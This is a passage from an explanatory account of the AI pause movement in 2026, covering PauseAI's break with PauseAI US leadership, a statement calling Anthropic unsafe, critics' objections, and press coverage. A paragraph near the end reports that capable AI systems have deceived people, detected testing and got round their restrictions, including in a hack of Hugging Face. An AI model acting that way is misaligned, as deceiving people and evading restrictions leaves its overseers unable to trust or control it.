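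Several of the field's best-known figures and organisations have moved towards the campaigners. MIRI, which once focused on technical research, now works for a worldwide halt. One of its employees attended PauseAI US's Washington conference in a personal capacity and wrote in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) that it was "really, really good". The Center for AI Safety, which had issued a statement in 2023 mild enough for Amodei to sign, organised a statement against his company, Anthropic, in 2026. Hubinger, who had hoped company policies would achieve what a pause would, now says that Anthropic is not clearly on track to make a superintelligence safe, but he has not said that he supports PauseAI's demands.

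### What safety researchers think of a pause

There seems to be no public survey on whether safety researchers support a pause. The February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field was instead about which areas of work needed more resources.

The July letter from AI company employees is the largest show of opinion from people close to the technology. By 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories:

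| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |

About one in ten of Anthropic's employees had signed, going by the company's size in November. That supports the claim that its staff are unusually worried, but it doesn't show that their worry restrains the company. Nearly a quarter of signatories stayed anonymous, even though Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division had signed under their own names. Some employees evidently thought that signing even a moderate request could hurt them.

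The letter did not call for a pause, and many of its signatories do not work on safety. A large and growing part of the field seems to want the option of a pause, but nobody knows how many people in it want a pause now.

### PauseAI disowns the leaders of PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US had been drifting apart for some time, and in mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes had stressed that the two organisations were distinct. PauseAI then went further and announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership", while inviting supporters in the United States to keep working with PauseAI.

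The reason it gave was that Elmore attacked people's character. PauseAI said it would continue to point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on the people behind them. It thought such attacks conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence, in principle and in their effects. It did not believe the movement could win by vilifying people it hoped to negotiate with, or grow on "personal drama and shaming". It also believed that the AI safety community was starting to change its mind and would support a pause if campaigners made it easy to do so.

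The attack on Sam Altman's home in April had made PauseAI more sensitive to all this. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* condemned the violence and presented an open, respectful community as the alternative. No evidence connects Elmore with any violence, and PauseAI US prohibits it. PauseAI worried that contempt for individuals could lead to violence even if the person expressing it did not intend that.

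Some of the complaints against Elmore were personal. One man who works on AI safety said she had harassed him online and compared him to a defender of slavery after he posted what he described as a joke about attending a conference with AI company staff. Someone else who looked up the exchange thought Elmore had read the post in the most natural way, since it didn't look like a joke. Others complained that she had driven away people who agreed with her about almost everything. These accounts came mostly from people already annoyed with her, but there were many of them.

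### Elmore's case for confrontation

Elmore does not consider her manner a side issue. In June 2026 she wrote, "There is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique," arguing that people at AI companies did not want to hear that they were doing wrong. She thinks it is wrong to work for these companies, defend them, or have friends with a stake in what they are building. She has also said that her attacks on individuals represent the views of PauseAI US.

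She argues that the world is in an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. She also says that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, even if they resent it at the time, and that confrontation brings in donations and recruits.

Elmore's supporters also make an argument about social norms. AI researchers at leading companies enjoy high status, and many people who think the work could kill everyone treat it as a respectable career. If the public saw it the way most people see reckless research on dangerous viruses, fewer talented people would do it. Liron Shapira interviewed Elmore about publicly shaming people who join AI companies. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, he objects to her habit of psychoanalysing people but credits her with a record of making others feel able to say more.

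Donations and recruits are the easiest part of this case to check, but PauseAI US has published little that would show whether the callouts produced them. A commentator who asked for evidence that condemnation shifts opinion noted that it had not been very effective in animal advocacy, where Elmore used to work. It also matters whom she condemns. Publicly shaming an executive might make the job less attractive to others. But Elmore has directed much of her anger at Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and effective altruists, who mostly agree with her about the danger and have little power over the companies, so shaming them is more likely to drive away supporters than to slow AI development.

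### How the safety community divided

Many people who disliked Elmore's methods also disliked PauseAI's reasons for rejecting them. Yudkowsky firmly sided with PauseAI on the split itself. He denied that it was petty infighting and said that in PauseAI's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organisation's name to do it. Asked whether he agreed with PauseAI's stated reasons, he said he was not endorsing them paragraph by paragraph.

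Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it absurd to treat an attack on someone's character as a kind of violence. He argued that people have to judge one another's character to cooperate, and that the safety community had gone wrong in the past by refusing to. Other readers asked why PauseAI needed to bring AI companies into negotiations at all, since a campaign for a treaty has to persuade governments. One suspected it of trying to placate funders. Another thought PauseAI had announced a general principle because that seemed less petty than listing everything Elmore had done.

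PauseAI's rule is too broad. Whether to trust a company's promise depends partly on whether its leaders are honest, and the rule bars campaigners from ever discussing that. One reader suggested a better version, in which organisations would stick to claims anyone can check, such as that Anthropic changed its policy, and leave judgements of people to individuals speaking for themselves. An organisation can't easily know an executive's motives, and its members will disagree about them. PauseAI would still have had a reason to break with Elmore under this version, because she claimed to speak for PauseAI US when she attacked people.

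The fiercest argument was over her call for "Nuremberg trials" of people who work at AI companies. In a blog post, she imagined a disaster that persuaded the world to pause AI, and asked what should happen to those responsible. She expected them to say they had broken no law, and pointed out that the defendants at Nuremberg had said the same.

Critics took this as a threat to execute people under laws that did not yet exist. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that societies use trials as an alternative to violence. He said he "absolutely" supported trials for AI company employees, but under existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment, and with the courts free to acquit. He thought it would be silly for a commitment to nonviolence to rule out trials.

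Habryka is right that asking for a fair trial is not a call for violence. But the people who know most about the dangers work at the companies, and a pause would need their evidence and cooperation. An engineer who expects to be prosecuted after a pause has a reason to keep quiet and to oppose any treaty that would bring prosecution closer. One commentator opposed the idea of Nuremberg trials, citing military strategists who advise leaving an enemy a way to retreat. A ban with criminal penalties, such as the one ControlAI drafted for Britain, avoids this problem if it applies only to what people do after it becomes law.

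### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that people on many sides of these disputes could sign. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing "to build it first". It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, although the company has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suits it. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

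Several of Anthropic's rivals are also racing to develop AI, and some do less about safety. The campaigners say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company and profits from the description. The Center for AI Safety makes more detailed charges, reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. It says Anthropic advertises self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

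Anthropic did drop the commitment. The charge about lobbying is only partly fair, because Anthropic also supported SB 53 and says it argued for a stronger version than California passed. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it is hard to argue that it hid the danger from them. Critics could answer that a company that believes this should not be selling shares.

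Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November. Five days later there were more than 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They came from groups that rarely agree:

| Group | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|
| Pause campaigners | Maxime Fournes, Joep Meindertsma, Holly Elmore, Andrea Miotti, Max Tegmark, Nate Soares |
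| Safety researchers | Geoffrey Irving, Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell |
| Critics of present harms | Rumman Chowdhury, Émile Torres |
| People who want AI faster or more open | Guillaume Verdon, George Hotz, Thomas Wolf |
| Scholars from other fields | Steven Pinker, Oliver Hart, Judea Pearl, Peter Scholze, Laurence Tribe |

Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so his signature is not evidence of support for a pause. Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin, another signatory, runs his own AI company. Both could gain if Anthropic lost its reputation. The signatories ask the public to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they propose no law or treaty, presumably because they could not have agreed on one.

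The statement's public list of signatories includes nobody from METR, Redwood Research or Apollo Research. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have signed other warnings, are not on it either. There are many possible reasons for these absences, including that nobody asked them to sign, but they suggest that the break with Anthropic has gone further among campaigners and academics than among the researchers who depend on access.

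Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That view may reflect Anthropic's lead as much as its conduct, since the leading company is the most likely to build a superintelligence first. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Coxon was among the speakers.

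Anthropic came closest to answering when a spokesperson told Nolan, in general terms, that the company had tried to show it could build AI carefully and still succeed, and that it remained true to its original vision. Investors were not put off, and valued the company at about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day. The statement may do more to discourage safety researchers from taking jobs there, though it is too early to tell.

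Fournes and Elmore both signed the statement less than three months after PauseAI disowned Elmore's leadership. Signing it did not break PauseAI's rule, because the statement criticises a company and names no individual.

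## What critics say about the movement

Safety researchers who disagree with pause campaigners mostly share their fear of AI, but many other critics do not, and they look for other motives behind the warnings. Writers on the left often argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies sell their products. Investors and members of the Trump administration argue that a few rich donors use such talk to hold the companies back. Both groups aim much of their criticism at AI executives and researchers, not at PauseAI or its allies. But the movement constantly repeats warnings from these insiders, so doubts about them weaken its case too.

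### Warnings as advertising

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction help sell AI, because a product that could end the world must be extremely powerful, and investors pay for power. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as "maximally important" and worth unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar case, and Olson's *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Even Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner on the February march, published an article attacking extinction talk. Jones's *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) calls such talk "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that makes a technology sound more impressive.

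AI companies' own statements invite the suspicion that warnings about AI serve as publicity. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed this as a way to "manufacture public trust" through fear. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, complains that news agencies turned the statement into a call for a pause, which gave the company free publicity ahead of its share sale. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings from AI companies "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks the companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain the benefits, justify the costs and state that they do not intend to cause existential damage.

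Jacob Coxon expected people to dismiss the warnings as marketing. He wrote in his resignation posts that they were "not a marketing stunt", as Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* reported. One rough check is whether the people who issue warnings support remedies that would cost them money, because someone who warns only to sell should avoid such remedies.

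| Warning | People with money in AI who backed it | What the remedy would do to their interests |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Elon Musk, who had just registered his own AI company, xAI | Possibly help, by stopping rivals while he caught up |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Nothing, since it proposed no remedy |
| Call for a ban, October 2025 | None of those three | End the race that their companies are trying to win |
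| Employees' letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff of AI companies, many presumably with shares | Probably hurt, by slowing their companies' growth |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Coxon, who kept his OpenAI shares but left before his Anthropic shares vested | Hurt |

The company heads behaved much as the critics would predict, signing the statement that required nothing of them but not the one that would have required major sacrifices. The employees and Coxon are harder to explain as salespeople. Warnings also don't always please investors. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that shares slipped on 14 September 2026 at the prospect of a slower AI build-out, after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called for slower development. But Anthropic still completed a record share sale two months later, so the warnings evidently did not deter buyers for long.

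Philip Ball goes further than most critics in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. The history does not support this, since Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had both published the argument for extinction risk before OpenAI existed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many insiders work with unreleased models every week and regard the danger as "a clear reality, not hype".

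Critics say that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products sound powerful. But people can sincerely believe something that also helps their business. Pause groups have no AI to sell, and their demands would keep the most profitable future products off the market. The charge does weaken one of their favourite arguments, that even the people building AI admit it could kill everyone, because executives gain from sounding powerful. The same warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who gave up money or a career to give it.

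### Rules that protect large companies

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, compared the debate to American Prohibition in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because they could profit from illegal sales. To Andreessen, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals.

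Bode, who has little else in common with Andreessen, also thinks the companies want rules that hinder smaller or foreign competitors. Other critics, according to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), believe instead that fear persuades regulators not to intervene, on the theory that only these companies can build the technology responsibly.

Companies' actions give some support to both suspicions. Anthropic backed California's 2025 safety law, which it could afford to comply with, and later circulated a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. But large AI companies opposed SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024, although it applied only to developers of the most powerful models. If they had mainly wanted regulation to keep out competitors, they should have been more supportive of that bill.

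Pause groups' proposals would mostly restrict the largest companies, since nobody else can afford frontier training. But a halt could still protect those companies from new competitors. Under MIRI's draft treaty, OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling their existing models, while a newcomer could not legally use enough compute to match them. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient methods, which could otherwise let a newcomer catch up with less compute. The leading companies would lose far more than they gained, because investors value them mainly for what they might build next. Stop AI's plan would remove their advantage over newcomers by destroying existing models too, but it would be much worse for everyone who uses those models.

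### Attention to present harms

The linguist Emily Bender has long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies make "unsubstantiated claims of power" so that the public will overlook environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* also called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial. A House of Lords committee found apocalyptic fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on nearer-term dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

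*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds an objection from the global South. People in rich countries who see extinction as the top risk may overlook harms already affecting poorer countries, such as organised misinformation in Kenya.

Campaigners reply that people can worry about more than one thing. The best evidence on this is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,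 how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

If the critics were right, people who read about extinction should have become less concerned about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table compares their ratings of these harms with the control group's.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Effect of extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
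| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | AI's capability to cause the harms (1–5) | +0.18 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction |
| May 2024 | The same | Impact (1–10) | −0.42, narrowly short of significance after correction |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability (1–5) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| June 2024 | The same | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07, not significant |
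| June 2024 | The same | Impact (1–10) | +0.11, not significant |

The correction allows for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, some of which would appear true by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it did not appear again in the larger experiment three weeks later. The headlines worked as intended, since people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it. But participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely.

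This experiment is good evidence that an extinction warning does not make the average reader care less about bias or jobs. It does not show whether years of such warnings change what newspapers print, what parliaments debate or what donors fund, because each participant read a few headlines once and answered straight away. Time and money are limited, so the warnings could draw both away from present harms even if people remain just as concerned about them. The few examples from Parliament do not suggest that this happens much. Several MPs spoke about present harms in the debate that PauseAI UK secured in December 2025.

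Other critics think extinction warnings do too little to hold people's attention. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to mobilise the public, argues that such warnings have not produced sustained action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. It recommends talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs. This agrees with the British trial in which extinction motivated people least, but the rise in sign-ups and turnout after Coxon's resignation shows that the message can sometimes get people to act.

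### The billion-dollar plot

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, blames public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt attributes more than $1 billion of spending to a small circle of donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fraudulent exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She calls the result a "top down" movement.

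The total is plausible for the whole field, but very little of it reached the protesters, which counts against the idea that donors manufactured the protests. PauseAI Global spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, or 0.06% of $1 billion. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's list, and its grants have paid for technical research, including work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bankman-Fried lost his fortune six months before Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI. Tallinn's fund turned down PauseAI US in 2024.

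The charge is stronger against the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time, far more than all the pause groups combined have spent. The institute then organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 call for a ban, and funded PauseAI. The donation therefore made much of the campaign's visible activity possible, even if nobody paid the scientists who signed.

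Sacks also claims that the money changed public opinion. He cites a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But when Ipsos asked the same question in 2022, before any pause group existed, only 35% of Americans agreed. Americans were already sceptical, and became slightly less so as the movement grew. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears were "not the ones the billionaires talk about". They worry about cheating, bias and jobs, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did. If a billion dollars' worth of propaganda about extinction had changed public opinion, extinction should be a more common fear.

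An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential and some unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Adelstein said that the fact that some wealthy people believe in a risk does not make it less serious.

### The comparison with religion

Andreessen's essay also describes concern about AI risk as a cult that expects an apocalypse, as cults tend to. In 2023 the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport suspects the leaders of AI companies of believing in a "futurist eschatology", in which they are prophets and superintelligence is a god that will heal or destroy the world.

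The movement does resemble a sect in some ways. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the end of humanity with great confidence in a book that many members treat as essential reading. Holly Elmore thinks it is wrong to have friends with a stake in building superintelligence, which sounds like a sect's rule about outsiders. However, PauseAI rejected her leadership, and it still welcomes members who disagree about almost everything except the pause. About half of those who join PauseAI Australia may not care much about extinction. MIRI also gave up its main line of research when it judged that the research was failing, which a group unable to question its beliefs would have struggled to do.

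Adelstein laughed at the charge against effective altruism, and said he would like to see a cult "saving 50,000 lives a year". This works better as a reply to the insult than to the worry behind it, since religious groups can do a lot of good and still be wrong about the end of the world. People who have built their friendships and careers around a belief, religious or not, may find it hard to give up, as may people who have built a company on the opposite belief.

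Newport's position is closer to the campaigners' than his language suggests. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he wants the companies to stop giving them hacking tools and letting them run for days without supervision. He thinks stopping would have almost no effect on the companies' projected revenue.

### Forecasts that cannot be checked in time

Andreessen asks what observation would prove the extinction argument wrong. No observation could settle the central claim before it was too late, because if superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the result. If this has not happened by a given year, a campaigner can say that it will happen later.

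Critics also say that the forecasts that can be checked have failed. In August 2025 Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that no model had pulled far ahead of the rest and that five American companies were competing hard, which he thought brought out the best in everyone. He added that this could change. His observation counts against people who expected one company's system to race ahead of the others, but much less against PauseAI, which fears close competition because any company that slowed down would fall behind.

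Several of the other failed predictions Jones lists, such as Bill Gates's promise to end spam, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Musk's date for landing on Mars, came from technology executives and are not evidence that campaigners predict badly. Jones also writes that there is no evidence of AI recursively improving itself. This is too strong, because Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development tasks, although no system has yet improved itself recursively without people.

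The 2023 pause letter is a fairer example. Companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed. A halt at that point would have delayed much useful technology. The Future of Life Institute can reply that it never predicted disaster from the next model, and that stopping early leaves a margin for error. But PauseAI still uses GPT-4 as its limit, and it has not explained what should change given the experience since then.

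Those quiet years count against some campaigners' forecasts more than others. Someone who in 2023 put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, spread evenly, would have given humanity about a 97% chance of surviving the first three years, so its survival is hardly evidence against that forecast. Someone who had been nearly certain of extinction by 2026 would have been wrong. Coxon's warning about this decade will be easier to judge in 2031, but he wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone, so people may still disagree about whether he was right.

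Intermediate predictions make a better test. Campaigners and safety researchers expected that more capable systems would deceive people, notice when somebody was testing them and get round their restrictions. All of this has now happened, most dramatically in the hack of Hugging Face. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the AI industry, takes such attacks seriously, but in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* he says he knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human. Campaigners can show systems escaping control, but not a system that could keep control against determined opposition, and this is now the more important gap in their evidence.

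Some critics expect a financial crash rather than the disaster the movement warns of. The LPE Project, a left-wing forum on law and political economy, argues that Senator Bernie Sanders has accepted the AI industry's claim that transformation is imminent and overlooked a growing financial bubble. A crash might slow frontier training more than any campaign has, but it would not show that the technology was harmless, just as the collapse of railway shares in the nineteenth century did not show that trains did not work.

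### The race with China

In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism about AI could make the United States lose its lead (Fortune, 2026). Trump, who agrees, wrote in September, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," and added that only China was happy about it.

This objection is fair to some of the movement's proposals. PauseAI wants the United States to act without waiting for a treaty, and the Sanders bill would pause American development by itself. It is much less fair to ControlAI, which rejects a unilateral halt, or to the marchers who asked company heads to stop only if everyone else did. There is no evidence that the campaign has slowed any American company.

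The American government has shown that it will restrict AI technology when it sees an advantage. In November it required data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain licences before giving Chinese customers access to advanced American chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). An international halt would depend on controls like these, but China would have to agree to them and the United States would have to accept similar ones at home.

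### "Doomer" as a political weapon

Investors took up the word "doomer" early. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should judge their statements accordingly. His firm has a large financial interest in the opposite view and later helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation. But committees on the safety and populist side outspent the industry's in the 2026 midterms.

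The insult reached many more people after Coxon resigned. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that the resignation announcement put every existing fear into one well-written tweet. He thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the dangers. The Pentagon was then in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so he was not a neutral judge of warnings from its staff.

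Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the uproar was a "psyop" timed for the elections. Sacks also demanded that Anthropic delay its share sale until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, which is odd if he thought the uproar was a hoax. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, but he defended Coxon against people who called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, or an entry-level employee.

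On 14 September, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to ABC News. He compared the fears to warnings about climate change, the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reported that Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed him.

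Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant it as a reason to distrust Amodei and others, but it is also a good objection to the theory that extinction talk is just marketing. If strict rules really would ruin the companies, leaders seeking profit would have little reason to call for them.

His posts were mostly about company heads, who are not pause campaigners. Gizmodo notes that Amodei's essays have also earned him the label "doomer". People therefore use the same word for the head of Anthropic and for those who picket its offices to shut it down. Coxon, who could claim to belong to either group, told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly".

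Trump sounded milder after the midterms, telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails," according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as regulation did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Even on 13 September, the day before he called the danger a hoax, he was not against some guardrails, according to Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026).

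On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's report, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) says he opposed "globalist regulation". A president who objects only to globalist rules might still sign strong American ones. Either position rules out the treaty that pause campaigners had hoped he would negotiate with Xi Jinping, whom he was due to meet later that day.

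## How the press has portrayed the movement

Journalists first treated the pause movement as a curiosity and later as a possible source of violence. In September 2026, when human extinction became a major news story, some prominent articles did not mention the movement. Researchers have analysed how newspapers cover AI risk in general, but nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how they cover the movement. This account therefore relies on selected articles, and a different selection might give a different impression.

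### Curiosity pieces, 2023–24

Politico sent a reporter to PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's Brussels office. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, called the five protesters "small but devoted", and the subheading called them "doomsayers". Volpicelli also described them as "anti-artificial intelligence", a label that journalists still use although PauseAI objects only to the most powerful general systems. But the article quoted the group's reason for protesting from a placard: "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable."

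That September, Meaker profiled PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, in WIRED, describing his "small band of followers" and their "modest protests". Meaker wrote that the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "may be extreme" but was gaining ground, and cited Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of AI companies as evidence, but used Meindertsma as an example of the "AI anxiety" such warnings were giving young people.

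Reports of the same protest can give different impressions of the movement depending on which details the journalist chooses. In May 2024, about 20 PauseAI supporters gathered outside the British science ministry. WIRED's report, quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, opened with a chant in which the protesters called for safe AI, asked themselves when they wanted it, and hesitated until someone offered "Later?" TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) described them chanting "stop the race, it's not safe". TIME quoted three of them, including a freelance writer who had lost work since ChatGPT came out but said she was mainly there because of greater dangers to come. Both reports may be accurate, but a reader of WIRED's opening would probably have taken the group less seriously.

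TIME also explained the demand but made it sound milder than it was. According to the article, development could resume if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations. The proposal PauseAI published that October required a guarantee of safety, which is much harder to provide than agreement to be evaluated.

### Danger and instability

Press coverage became darker after Stop AI's co-founder Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025. On 2 December, The San Francisco Standard called Kirchner "volatile" in a headline. On 4 December, Politico ran a newsletter headlined "The 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate", and The Atlantic published "The Strange Disappearance of an Anti-AI Activist".

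A Politico headline about PauseAI used the word "rag-tag". Two and a half years later, a Politico headline about Stop AI used "unhinged", in quotation marks that suggest the word was somebody else's. In The Atlantic, Kaitlyn Tiffany distinguished clearly between the groups. She called PauseAI "notably staid" and quoted its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who said that its protesters stand in one place and do not block streets. Tiffany also wrote that some people consider extinction by AI little more than a fantasy and others consider it almost inevitable.

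Some commentators spread the blame more widely. A writer in City Journal, a conservative American magazine, saw "the near-exact conditions necessary to create a righteous assassin" in Kirchner and Stop AI. The writer gave Stop AI credit for alerting the police, but summarised the case that AI could cause human extinction in one sentence, calling the arguments "too involved to revisit here". Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* blamed the movement's language for turning "abstract fears of technology" into threats against real people.

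Such articles should cover the arguments about the danger, so that readers have some idea of whether the fears have any basis. The right advice to campaigners depends on this. They should stop spreading the fears if there is no basis for them, but if the danger is real, they should warn people in ways that are less likely to drive anyone to violence.

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Fortune called PauseAI and Stop AI "anti-AI groups" in a headline, but distinguished between them in the article. It explained why Stop AI's founders had left PauseAI, and that PauseAI US was a separate organisation. It quoted a leader from each side of that split, a critic of the movement and an academic who studies anti-technology extremism. It did not quote any AI researchers, and said only that PauseAI wanted to halt "dangerous frontier AI" when describing the group's demand.

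In July, The Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "The Hard-Line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI". An alleged threat and a disappearance had brought Stop AI far more attention than Wynd Kaufmyn's trial did.

### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic changed how journalists wrote about extinction much more than how they wrote about campaigners. In 2023 WIRED had called the idea that AI could cause extinction possibly "extreme". Three years later Axios pointed out that some of AI's most influential figures had been saying this for years. Axios also explained that the numbers sounded so shocking because the public hears a 10% chance of doom as a safety alarm, while inside an AI company it can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology.

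To illustrate the risk from AI, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. PauseAI had used almost the same comparison in the press release for its first protest. Axios probably arrived at it independently, but brought the movement's argument to a mass audience without mentioning PauseAI or any other pause group.

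CBS News polled Americans on whether they wanted to slow AI development or stop it. Forlini, an AI reporter at Fortune, wrote that Coxon's warning might be the first about AI to truly reach the mainstream. An arts journalist in Forlini's group chat had asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Forlini thought everyone should be asking this question, and complained that Coxon had not answered it. He had offered no documents, no example of executives ignoring a danger, and no proposed law.

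The complaint about evidence was fair, since Coxon's posts revealed no particular misconduct. The complaint about remedies was less fair, because he suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and PauseAI and ControlAI had already worked out remedies in detail.

Gizmodo found the uproar over Jacob Coxon's warning funny because insiders had been saying the same thing for years. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* recommended that someone read the warning aloud by a campfire, "holding a flashlight under their chin", and its writer was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to what was "not-at-all breaking news". The article still fairly summarised Coxon's main point, that competition between companies could produce AI nobody can control. Axios also noticed how long insiders had been giving this warning, but took it as a reason for concern.

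### How much readers learned

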